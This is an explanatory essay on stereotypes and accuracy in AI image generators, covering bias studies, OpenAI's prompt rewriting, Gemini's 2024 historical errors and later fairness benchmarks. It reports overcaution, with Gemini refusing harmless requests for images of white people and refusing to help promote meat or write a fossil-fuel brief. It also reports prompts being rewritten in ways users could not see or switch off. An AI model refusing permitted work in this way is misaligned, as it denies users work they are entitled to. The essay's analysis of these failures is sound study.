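# Should AI models counter stereotypes even at the cost of historical or statistical accuracy?

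## Stereotypes in image generators and OpenAI's first correction, 2022–2023

A text-to-image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Someone who types "a scientist" hasn't specified a gender or race, but the picture has to show a particular person. In its simplest form, the dispute is over what share of the scientists in many such pictures should be women. It began with the first popular image generators in 2022 and had reached US federal policy by late 2026. Researchers found that the models exaggerated demographic stereotypes, and companies responded by steering them toward more varied depictions of people. Critics objected that the steered pictures no longer matched the world. After Google's Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race in February 2024, they also objected that the pictures no longer matched the past.

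Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, many of them from the web, and the model learns which visual features tend to go with which words. To make a new picture, most of these systems start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. Whatever the prompt leaves open, such as skin color or the furniture in the room, depends on the learned associations and the starting noise, so the same prompt can produce different pictures. A novelist can write about a scientist for a whole page without settling the character's race, but an image model has to give the scientist a particular appearance.

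### Choosing a reference distribution

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, prompted four models with the names of 30 professions, generated 50 images for each, and sorted the people into men and women by hand. The models were Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Cascade; Meta's Emu, used through WhatsApp; and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, used through its programming interface (API) rather than ChatGPT. Newer models have since replaced all four. For the prompt "a scientist", the researchers compared the results with a UNESCO figure of 30% for women's share of scientists. The gaps below are in percentage points.

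| Model | Women among "scientists" | Gap from 30% (workforce) | Gap from 50% (equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade | 0% | −30 | −50 |
| SDXL | 4% | −26 | −46 |
| Emu | 32% | +2 | −18 |
| DALL-E 3 | 76% | +46 | +26 |

Compared with the actual workforce, DALL-E 3 is the least accurate of the four models, off by 46 percentage points, while SDXL is off by 26. Compared with equal shares, DALL-E 3 is off by 26 points and SDXL by 46. Emu comes closest in both comparisons, but its 32% is based on only 50 images and has a margin of error of about 13 points, so its near-match with the workforce may be partly luck.

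The reference distribution is the mix of groups against which someone judges a model's outputs. Hammad and Sowah used parity, meaning equal shares for each group, in their statistical tests, but left open whether real-world figures would be a better standard. Workforce statistics are the obvious alternative, but they differ by country and year. One could also use the whole population, the images in the model's training data, or, for a prompt about the past, the historical record.

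The 30% figure can only be used to judge the accuracy of a set of pictures. A single picture of a woman in a laboratory is not inaccurate, since such women exist, but a single picture of a named historical person or event can be.

Stereotype amplification occurs when a model's output shows a larger group imbalance than the reference distribution. SDXL is a clear case, with a split of 96 to 4 compared with 70 to 30 in the workforce. DALL-E 3's split of 24 to 76 is also more lopsided than the workforce's, but in the opposite direction, so "overcorrection" describes it better. If parity is the reference, there is no imbalance to amplify, and any skew counts as a fault.

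### Stereotypes in Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used the US workforce as their reference. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose developers had published all its components. The main prompts consisted of "A photo of the face of" followed by a job or a description, and did not mention race or gender. The team generated 100 images for each prompt.

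They labeled the faces using CLIP, the component of Stable Diffusion that relates text to images and can turn any picture into a list of numbers (a vector). They took photographs of 100 white, 100 Black and 100 Asian people, and of 75 men and 75 women, from the Chicago Face Dataset, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They averaged the photographs' vectors within each category to get one typical vector for "white", one for "female" and so on. They then gave each generated face the label whose typical vector was closest to the face's own, measured by the angle between the two.

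The team compared these labels with 2021 US Bureau of Labor Statistics data for ten occupations. Of the generated software developers, 99% were white, compared with 56% in the workforce. Every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female. In the labor data, cooks are more often white than chefs are, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. This reversal is hard to reconcile with the defense that a model merely exaggerates true statistics. Bianchi and colleagues read it as a pattern of prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

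The reliability of the 99% figure depends on how CLIP encodes faces, and CLIP is part of the model being tested. A labeling error would have to be very large to erase a 43-point gap, but the study's smaller gaps are less certain. The study uses American racial categories, with no separate category for Hispanic or mixed-race people, and its published results distinguish only white from non-white. It also uses the US workforce as its standard, which may not be the right one for users in Lagos or Seoul.

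The same team tested ten prompts describing people for whom no labor data exist. "An attractive person" produced faces with pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair. "A thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown men with beards. Since there is no known ratio for these pictures to exaggerate, Bianchi and colleagues base their objection on harm, citing psychological research that links repeated exposure to stereotyped images with discrimination and hostility. They did not test how viewers react to generated pictures.

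Some of their results concern failure to follow the prompt rather than ratios or harm. When asked for "a white poor person", Stable Diffusion mostly drew people with darker skin and added features such as blue eyes. When asked for "an African man and his mansion", it drew a simple hut or a broken structure, though Google's image search could find a photograph of an African man in front of an ornate house. Adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt made the images of software developers and flight attendants more varied, but the terrorists still looked Middle Eastern. In cases like these, countering the stereotype and giving an accurate picture are the same task.

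OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had guardrails against stereotyping by then, and its pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both genders, but other stereotypes got through. An African man's house looked more worn than an American man's. The prompt "A disabled woman leading a meeting" produced a visibly disabled woman listening to somebody else, but when the team replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the woman led the meeting. Bianchi and colleagues took these examples from the first page of results. Throughout the study they deliberately favored striking cases because, they argued, vivid images make people act on a risk in a way that rates often don't. The study therefore shows that such failures happened, and roughly how large they were for ten jobs in one model, but not how often an ordinary user would have run into them.

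### How much the training captions explain

Comparing the pictures with the workforce also does not show where the excess comes from. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, instead compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training images. The paradox is that a model learns to imitate its training data, yet its output can be more skewed than that data.

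They covered 62 occupations and used four prompts, including the "photo of the face" wording from the earlier study, with 500 images per prompt and occupation. On the other side they sampled 500 training images per occupation from LAION, the public collection of web images and captions on which Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it. CLIP again did the labeling, this time for gender only. Amplification for one occupation is

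$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated images and $T$ the percentage among the training images. A positive $A$ means that the generated pictures lie further from an even split than the data do. (The calculation leaves out occupations whose skew changes direction.)

Women made up about 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer but only 10% of the generated images of engineers, so $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ points. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training sample, 68% of the female mechanics had a caption that gave their gender, against 30% of the male ones. The test prompts don't mention gender, so the fair comparison is with training captions that don't either. Women made up about 10% of those engineer images too, and $A$ falls to zero.

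Across all occupations and prompts, the raw comparison gave an average amplification of 12.57 points. Dropping captions with gender words reduced it to 8.66. Selecting captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 6.76 alone and to 4.35 when combined with the first correction. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification was 0.68 points. After both corrections, it was 1.11 points for the "photo of the face" prompt but 8.72 for "a portrait photo of", and the researchers don't explain why it varied so much with phrasing.

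This mostly answers the charge that Stable Diffusion adds a large skew during training. It doesn't help a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, and real users do write short prompts without gender words. It also doesn't address the finding that 99% of the generated software developers were white. That finding compares the images with the workforce, and Seshadri and colleagues measured neither race nor the workforce. They note that comparing images with training data answers a different question from comparing them with the workforce.

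Their data also point toward a remedy. Where a caption did state a gender, the generated person matched the gender in the training image 98.41% of the time. If the bare word "engineer" brings the default with it, one more word can usually override the default, at least for gender. (The "white poor person" is a reminder that it doesn't always work for race.)

### OpenAI's changes to data and prompts

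OpenAI began with the training data, using safety filters to remove violent and sexual images before training. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that, as a side effect, a test model's results for the prompt "a ceo" went from mostly men to almost exclusively men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

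OpenAI corrected this by giving some images more weight in training. A classifier estimated the probability that each remaining image came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. An image with a probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, as if it appeared four times. This reduced the changes in the two words' frequencies to about 1%. Because the weights were designed to match the unfiltered collection, they corrected the skew that filtering had introduced but not the skew that was already there.

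On July 18, 2022 OpenAI added something else. It announced the change in a short post, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, as a technique that would make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The post did not explain the technique, but users worked it out quickly. Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, recount how Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got back people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian". Somebody had evidently put those words at the end of the prompt, and the model had painted them on the sign. In New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022), a company spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was adding words. Prompt rewriting, as the practice is known, went roughly like this:

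1. The user types a prompt such as "firefighter".
2. Software checks whether the prompt describes a generic person and leaves race and gender open.
3. If so, the software adds a race and a gender, chosen at random "with weights based on the world's population".
4. The image model draws a picture from the longer prompt. The user sees the picture but not the added words.

The method leaves the image model unchanged, which makes it cheap and quick to deploy but limits what it can correct. Adding words for race and gender will vary the people in a set of firefighter images, but it won't stop the model from giving an African man a run-down house or make it show a disabled woman leading a meeting. This probably explains the uneven results that Bianchi and colleagues got from DALL-E 2.

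By choosing the weights, OpenAI also chose which population the images should match. Roughly half the world's people are women, so for gender the weights amount to parity, whether the prompt is "nurse" or "firefighter". For race, they match neither equal shares nor the workforce of any particular country. OpenAI presented the change as a gain in accuracy, which it was relative to the world's population, but it could easily make images of firefighters less representative of the people who actually do the job.

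OpenAI reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company gave neither the starting rate nor the number of users. The rating also measures only whether people noticed more variety, which the added words were almost certain to produce. It doesn't show whether users found the pictures more accurate or closer to what they had wanted.

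Early critics mostly complained that the fix was shallow or secret. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it "a sticking plaster" in New Scientist, and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected that outsiders could not assess a system whose workings the company kept secret. Offert and Phan argued that OpenAI had changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model. In their view, the pictures generated without this change contained no statistical error, because they accurately portrayed the whiteness that has long dominated Western visual culture. That culture is another possible reference distribution, though they meant the point as an indictment of it, not as a standard to aim for.

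In October 2023, with DALL-E 3, OpenAI began using a language model to rewrite prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, turned vague requests into long, detailed prompts for the image model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures had tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to specify more diverse people where the user had left this open. OpenAI tested how well the system did what it wanted, using scores that are meaningful only relative to one another. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Passing the prompt through a second language model raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience.

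In one odd error, a prompt about tiny potato kings in a golden potato palace came back with a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles standing among the potato citizens. In another test, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park also changed the scenery behind him. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could alter the meaning of a prompt. It also made a more modest claim than it had in 2022, saying that its default mix of people might not match "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

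Outside testers could sometimes see the rewritten prompts. In Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*, the testers reported that the words "a group of" seemed to trigger the diversity language, while the rewritten prompt for "rich people" had none and described ballrooms, champagne and chandeliers. If so, an incidental phrase could determine whether a user got a varied set of people.

In *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (2023), OpenAI told programmers that GPT-4 rewrote every prompt sent through the API and that they could not disable this, though they could include instructions to the rewriter in the prompt. Hammad and Sowah tried this with the prompt "A Doctor", which the system had previously rewritten to describe a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they added that the prompt was complete and asked for no changes, the system still rewrote it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern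 man in his forties.

Their wider results suggest how far the correction could overshoot. DALL-E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions. Women made up 73% of its pilots, compared with the 5.8% the researchers cite for real pilots, and 83% of its astronauts, compared with 16.9% of NASA's. Hammad and Sowah attribute this to the prompt rewriting, which is plausible because the rewritten prompts they quote specify a gender. But OpenAI had found that DALL-E 3's pictures of people already leaned female before the tuning, and Hammad and Sowah did not count how often the rewritten prompts asked for a woman. An earlier Australian test of DALL-E 3, which they cite, found that only 29.7% of the medical figures it drew were women.

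## Gemini's historical errors of February 2024 and the arguments they set off

Google added an image generator to its Bard chatbot at the start of February 2024. On February 8, it renamed the chatbot Gemini (SiliconANGLE, *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies*, 2024). The images came from Imagen 2, a separate text-to-image model. Three weeks after adding the generator, Google stopped it from producing any images of people.

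### What users found

The complaints began with ordinary prompts. In the week of February 19, a former Google employee posted on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", attaching results for prompts such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that seemed to show almost nobody white. By February 21, other users were posting images from historical prompts, including Black Founding Fathers, Black Vikings, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) and Gizmodo.

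Adi Robertson of The Verge tried some of these prompts that day and reported the results in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). "The Founding Fathers" produced groups of almost entirely white men, while "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what looked like three women of color and an Asian American man. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, and the first was white. Two Black men served there in the 1870s, so drawing only white senators would also have been wrong. On Robertson's desktop, Gemini refused to draw a German soldier from 1943, but in a colleague's mobile app it drew a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

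Gemini also refused many requests for images of white people. In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (The New York Times, 2024), Ross Douthat cited users who were refused when they asked for a group of white people but not when they specified another race.

Most of this evidence is screenshots that people shared because they were striking. It shows that Gemini made these errors, but nobody measured how often. Robertson's images of white Founding Fathers suggest either that the same prompt could produce both accurate and inaccurate results or that Google had already started patching Gemini.

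### Google's explanation

On February 21 Google admitted to "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but defended showing a wide range of people. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep doing so for open-ended prompts and adjust the system for historical ones (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The next day, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

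On February 23, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave a fuller account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), citing two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for prompts like "football players" but had not accounted for prompts where showing a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it misclassified as sensitive.

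The tuning accounts for the Vikings and the model's caution for the refusals, so they need separate fixes. Exempting history from the tuning would not help a user whose request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" (Raghavan's own example of a prompt Gemini should follow) was refused, and a less cautious model would still have drawn an Asian woman in a German uniform. Raghavan denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group, but he didn't explain why the model had treated requests for white people as more sensitive than requests for others.

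He also never mentioned prompt rewriting, the technique OpenAI had used since 2022, but outsiders inferred that Google used it too. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed both the refusals and the historical errors to Gemini rewriting users' prompts. Gemini introduced Robertson's senators as "diverse", a word the prompt did not contain, which supports this explanation at least for the errors. The tuning and rewriting accounts may also describe the same thing, if Google had trained the chatbot to write varied descriptions of people for Imagen 2. Google confirmed only the tuning.

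On February 27 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable". *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) printed the memo in full. The memo covered text as well as pictures, since users had by then got Gemini to equate Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, but did not say what mix of people Gemini should show.

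Google spoke of relaunching within weeks, but Gemini began generating images of people again only in late August 2024, with a newer model, Imagen 3. The feature was available first to paying subscribers, in English. Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of minors, and very violent or sexual scenes, limits that have little to do with either of the causes Raghavan gave for the errors.

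### One company's culture or a shared technique

Some former Google employees blamed the company's politics. "The model is just a reflection of the people who trained it," one told The Free Press (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2024). Reed Albergotti, the Semafor reporter who published Pichai's memo, disagreed. He thought that nobody at Google had set out to draw Black Vikings, and that engineers had tried to reduce bias with guardrails on top of the model but botched the attempt, as any company building such products might.

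Similar failures elsewhere support Albergotti's view, at least for pictures. In March 2024 Axios reported that Meta's image generator was also putting people of the wrong race or sex into historical scenes. The same month, Semafor reported that Adobe's Firefly had drawn Black Vikings and Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. Adobe had trained Firefly largely on licensed stock photographs, and it did not have Google's reputation for employee activism. The same error at three companies suggests a common method, though critics could reply that the companies also share a political culture.

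In April 2024 The Verge reported that Meta's image generator repeatedly drew two Asian people when asked for an Asian man with a white woman. This looks like Stable Diffusion's trouble with "a white poor person", where learned associations overrode an explicit request. A diversity intervention would be unlikely to produce this error.

### The "woke AI" critique

Musk, whose company xAI makes a competing chatbot, called Gemini "woke" and "racist". Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, said he could understand worrying about bias when a model depicts "theoretical scenarios". But many of Gemini's pictures concerned actual history, and Thompson compared them to the falsified records in George Orwell's *1984*. At first he blamed Google's timidity, saying the company was so afraid of bad press that it was giving up its mission of organizing the world's information.

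Gemini's text answers changed Thompson's mind. The model would not help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and it gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality (rules on how internet providers treat traffic) had caused more harm. Thompson saw in these answers a consistent viewpoint, which the statistician Nate Silver had called "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors". He concluded that Google now believed it had a duty to tell users what to think. He wanted the company to remove the employees responsible and the managers who had let them "run amok", up to and including Pichai. He also wanted open-source models to flourish so that users could go elsewhere.

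Google conceded the complaint about historical errors within days. The complaint about unequal treatment is just as strong, because a system that draws a Black teacher on request but refuses to draw a white one fails by every standard in this dispute, including Raghavan's. The evidence for hidden steering is mixed. Krawczyk said publicly that Google designed its image generation to reflect its global user base, but users could not see what the system did to a particular request.

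Thompson's claim about motive is weaker. The text answers are better evidence for it than the pictures, but users picked out these examples too, and an overcautious model would also refuse to promote meat. Silver's other point, which Stratechery also quotes, depends less on intent. He argues that asking for Vikings or hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case", so Google should have caught the problem before launch.

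### The reply from AI ethics

Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her. Writing in Time, she agreed with Silver that Google should have seen the problem coming, and blamed a failure to do AI ethics properly. Developers are supposed to list a system's foreseeable uses, including malicious ones, and work out what a good result would be for each. Historical pictures are an obvious use to include, but Google had instead applied a "one size fits all" fix. Mitchell guessed that the people best at anticipating uses had too little power inside the company.

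She did not want Google to drop the correction. She thought the developers had been right to expect that, without it, the model would show too many white people in neutral or positive situations.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) gives a sense of what unsteered output looked like at the time. The researchers generated 10,000 pictures of "a person" with SDXL and labeled them with their own classifier. White people made up 47% and Black people 33%, while East and Southeast Asians, who are more than a quarter of humanity, made up 3% and Indians 5%. None of the pictures of "a terrorist" showed a white person. In 1,000 pictures for each race, white faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least. So turning the steering off would not have given users a neutral picture of the world. This doesn't excuse Gemini's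 errors, since there was no reason to diversify pictures of German soldiers in 1943.

By this point the two camps agreed on more than their tone suggested. Thompson and Mitchell both objected to the historical pictures, and neither defended the refusals. The remaining dispute was over generic prompts, such as "a CEO", where no record settles who should appear.

### Showing the world as it is

One answer is to match the real figures. Outsiders can check whether a model does this, and the company doesn't have to decide what society should look like. Users also seem to want roughly this.

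Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, surveyed 719 US adults. Participants first estimated the share of men or women in six categories, including CEOs, nurses and thieves, among unrelated questions meant to hide the purpose. Each then saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people from one category, with zero to ten women, and picked the most appropriate mix. The choice exactly matched the participant's estimate in 26% of cases. Only 5% chose an even split that differed from their estimate, and 12% wanted the minority gender to be the majority. Another 14% wanted only the dominant gender, apparently because they were looking for a typical example. Men and women answered similarly.

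But participants' standard was their own guess at the real mix. For CEOs, they guessed 80% men on average and wanted about 66%. Richter and colleagues put the real figure for the 500 largest US companies at roughly 90%, so the mix participants wanted was closer to an even split than to the mix at those companies. For firefighters, what participants wanted did not differ significantly from what they believed the mix to be.

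The study covers only gender, and Richter and colleagues stress that a preference doesn't determine what is fair. Matching the figures also requires choosing a country and a year. And a model that always draws the most common type will show a 70% majority as 100%.

### Showing the world as it should be

The aspirational argument is that pictures help shape what people expect, so a model that copies today's imbalances helps preserve them. Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, allow that temporarily over-representing a group could draw attention to discrimination. The aspirational argument depends on pictures changing people's beliefs.

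Pictures of people in an occupation strengthen viewers' gender associations with it, at least for a short time. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), published a week before the Gemini controversy, reports an experiment that 423 Americans completed. Each participant looked up 22 occupations. One group searched Google Images for pictures, another searched Google News for descriptions, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Ignoring direction, the ratings of those who had looked at pictures were 0.06 stronger than those of either other group, and the other two groups barely differed.

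That shift is small on a scale from 0 to 1, given that the pictures people found were 0.42 more gendered than the text. Some occupations shifted much more. "Model", for example, went from −0.32 in the text group to −0.62 in the picture group. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025) reports a follow-up with 459 people, in which searching for pictures of occupations also affected hiring preferences.

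Experiments with AI-generated images support the same conclusion. Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people six faces at a time and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants then saw Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterward. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The experiment had 100 participants, and a follow-up replicated the result.

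Those studies show that stereotyped pictures can strengthen stereotypes. The aspirational case also depends on varied pictures weakening them, which AlDahoul and colleagues tested. Their participants saw six pictures of people in one profession and then estimated, for example, what percentage of US accountants are men. Participants who saw three men and three women gave lower estimates than people who had seen no pictures, while those who saw six men gave higher ones. It made no difference whether the researchers credited the pictures to AI or to an artist. For race, the varied pictures lowered estimates of the white share, but all-white pictures had no significant effect.

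AlDahoul and colleagues call the lower estimates a reduction in bias, but they compared the estimates with other people's guesses rather than with the true shares. Suppose 70% of a profession are men. If varied pictures lowered people's guesses from 70% to 60%, the pictures would have misinformed them, but the study would score this as the same improvement as a correction from 80% to 70%. The participants had also just stated the perceived race and gender of every face, which probably made them think about what the next question was about.

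The evidence that makes the aspirational case possible also supports its critics, because pictures that can correct beliefs can also distort them. In a separate task of judging moving dots, Glickman and Sharot found that people became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm and more biased when they worked with a biased one. None of these experiments shows a lasting change in people's stated beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues found a difference after three days, but it was on a test of unconscious associations, and they call those results only suggestive.

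The aspirational case defeats its own purpose when applied to historical pictures. Robertson pointed out that a picture of an 1800s Senate that includes women of color erases the discrimination that kept them out. Someone who wants pictures to teach people about injustice has reason to want that Senate drawn accurately.

### Letting the context or the user decide

Google's stated policy after the errors was to show a range of people for open-ended prompts and to be accurate for specific or historical ones. Mitchell wanted much the same, with a system that first determines whether the user wants a historical picture or a diverse one. This would have prevented the worst of Gemini's pictures, but it requires detailed historical information and a correct reading of what the picture is for. A US senator in 1875 could be a Black man but not a woman, for example, and "a Viking" could be for a school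 lesson or a fantasy game. Mistakes would again lead to wrong pictures or needless refusals. Even when the system correctly treats "a CEO" as an open-ended prompt, it still needs a rule for what mix of people to show.

The user could supply the reference distribution. Friedrich and colleagues built Fair Diffusion, a tool that lets people give a model separate fairness instructions while it generates a picture, without retraining it. AlDahoul and colleagues instead made 12 specialized versions of SDXL, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had software pick among them at random in proportions the user sets. With equal proportions, the gender split across professions and attributes came out close to even. Letting the user set the proportions makes the reference distribution visible, which answers the objection to hidden steering. But the software would apply the same random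 selection to a German soldier in 1943, so someone would still have to know when to switch it off.

Nobody disputes that a model should follow explicit requests, and Gemini's failure to do so was perhaps its least defensible fault. But even if users can choose, a model still needs a default, because most people will type "a CEO" and leave the settings alone. Richter and colleagues suggest that companies may depart from what users expect as long as they openly state the values that guided them, which OpenAI did not do when it added hidden words to users' prompts in 2022.

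Users also choose pictures for other people. The participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment did not write the prompt for the pictures of financial managers, and most people who see an AI picture in an advertisement or a slide deck did not write its prompt. When users pick from several pictures, they don't always pick the most accurate one. Some participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images* (2025) preferred pictures that felt relatable or looked better. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports experiments with 2,994 US adults, who made fewer biased choices when the selection contained fewer stereotyped pictures. Making them aware of the problem was not enough on its own.

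## Tests of diversity against accuracy, 2024–2026

The screenshots of February 2024 showed that Gemini could get history wrong, but not how accurate image models are without a diversity intervention or how much accuracy they lose on average with one. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure both in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, scores demographic factuality, or how closely the race and gender of the people in a picture match those of the people who took part in the historical event.

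### Historical pictures with and without steering

DoFaiR has 756 items, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each consists of a historical event and a role that people played in it. The benchmark works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposes famous events for a given period, culture and majority group, with three roles for each event.
2. Software searches Wikipedia for passages about the people in each role. GPT-4o reads the passages and labels which groups took part and which was the largest.
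3. An image model receives a prompt asking for the faces of representative people in that role at that event.
4. A classifier called FairFace finds the faces in the picture and gives each one of seven racial labels and one of two genders.
5. Software compares the groups in the picture with the groups in the label.

Two people checked 130 items by hand and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

For race, the most useful score is the share of the seven categories that a picture correctly shows as present or absent. If only white people took part in an event, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it is correct for white people and for the four groups absent from both the event and the picture. That gives it a score of 5/7, or 71%. A picture can therefore score fairly well while making the kind of mistake that Gemini's users complained about.

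Wan and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 with two diversity instructions from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other added that anyone could hold the role regardless of skin color or race. They then tried three ways to correct the inaccuracies the instructions caused.

| DALL-E 3, race items | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.90% | 64.90% |
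| Diversity instruction alone | 56.63% | 56.39% |
| Plus "think step by step" | 64.81% | 62.92% |
| Plus facts a language model recalls | 66.09% | 60.89% |
| Plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 69.46% |

The average DALL-E 3 picture was wrong on about 2.5 of the seven categories without the instruction and 3 with it. The instruction made the model less accurate, but most of the errors also occurred without it.

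OpenAI was already rewriting every prompt sent to DALL-E 3 through the API, even when the researchers added no diversity instruction, so some of the baseline errors may come from OpenAI's own steering. But Stable Diffusion 2.0, which the researchers ran themselves, scored 63.70% without an instruction and 58.56% or 60.79% with one, so a model can do this badly without hidden rewriting.

The classifier probably accounts for some of the errors too. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, checked FairFace on 100 generated images and found that it got race wrong about 20% of the time. In a picture of several people, one mislabeled face can add a racial group that isn't there. Because the same classifier labeled all the pictures, the differences between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves.

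Wan and colleagues' headline figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence from the historical record under diversity instructions, makes the cost look much larger. Divergence is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by the number of possible groups. The figure averages four increases for DALL-E 3, about 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large because gender divergence started at only 5.22%. It rose by about 16 percentage points, to about 21%, while race divergence rose by 9 to 12 points from 19%. The 309% may also come from a copying error, since all four DALL-E 3 scores in that row are identical to Stable Diffusion's. A correction might not change much, though, because the other instruction gave nearly the same result.

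Asking a language model to reason step by step before writing the image prompt helped, but its output sometimes correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event and then set out how to change that. The researchers' own method, fact-augmented intervention, gives the language model historical information about who took part to include in the image prompt. With facts from Wikipedia, this method made DALL-E 3 more accurate than it had been with no diversity instruction.

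That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the facts came from Wikipedia through the same search procedure that had produced the benchmark's labels. The test shows that DALL-E 3 can use the right facts when it gets them, but provides less evidence about whether a deployed system would find them. Stable Diffusion 2.0 couldn't produce meaningful pictures from the longer prompts. Both models are now old, and the researchers couldn't test Gemini because Google had paused its pictures of people.

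### Later ways of steering

Many newer image models pass the user's prompt through a language model, which follows standing instructions called a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such models with four that lack a language model and found more demographic skew in the first group. Removing the system prompt weakened the link between neutral job titles and gender, which suggests that some of the stereotyping happens before image generation begins.

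Their method, FairPro, has the language model write a new system prompt for each request. The model first identifies stereotypes the request might bring up, then writes instructions to avoid them while keeping whatever the user specified. For "a female data engineer", the person should stay female while her age and ethnicity vary.

On a scale where 0 means equal shares, the skew for plain job titles fell modestly, from 0.859 to 0.804 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.746 for SANA1.5. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts stayed at 0.277 for Qwen-Image but fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA1.5. The extra step increased computation by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5. Using the same instruction to be fair for every request made the skew slightly worse in both models.

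FairPro is designed for parity, so a better score can mean a worse match with the workforce. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose equal shares, US figures, global figures or another mix. A language model looks up the figures and returns them with sources and a confidence level. In the paper's example for doctors, the figures are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The software then divides the batch of pictures in those proportions and names a group in each prompt.

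Dividing the batch in advance into equal shares raised the two darkest of six skin types from under 2% to 30% of the pictures of high-prestige jobs, against a target of a third. Two earlier methods overshot badly on the same test, and one of them, EntiGen, produced dark skin in 77.9% of those pictures. Nizam and Davis think this happened because captions seldom mention light skin, so asking for dark skin affects the model strongly and asking for light skin has little effect. Seshadri and colleagues had found a similar pattern in captions that mention gender. Dividing the batch in advance greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it entirely.

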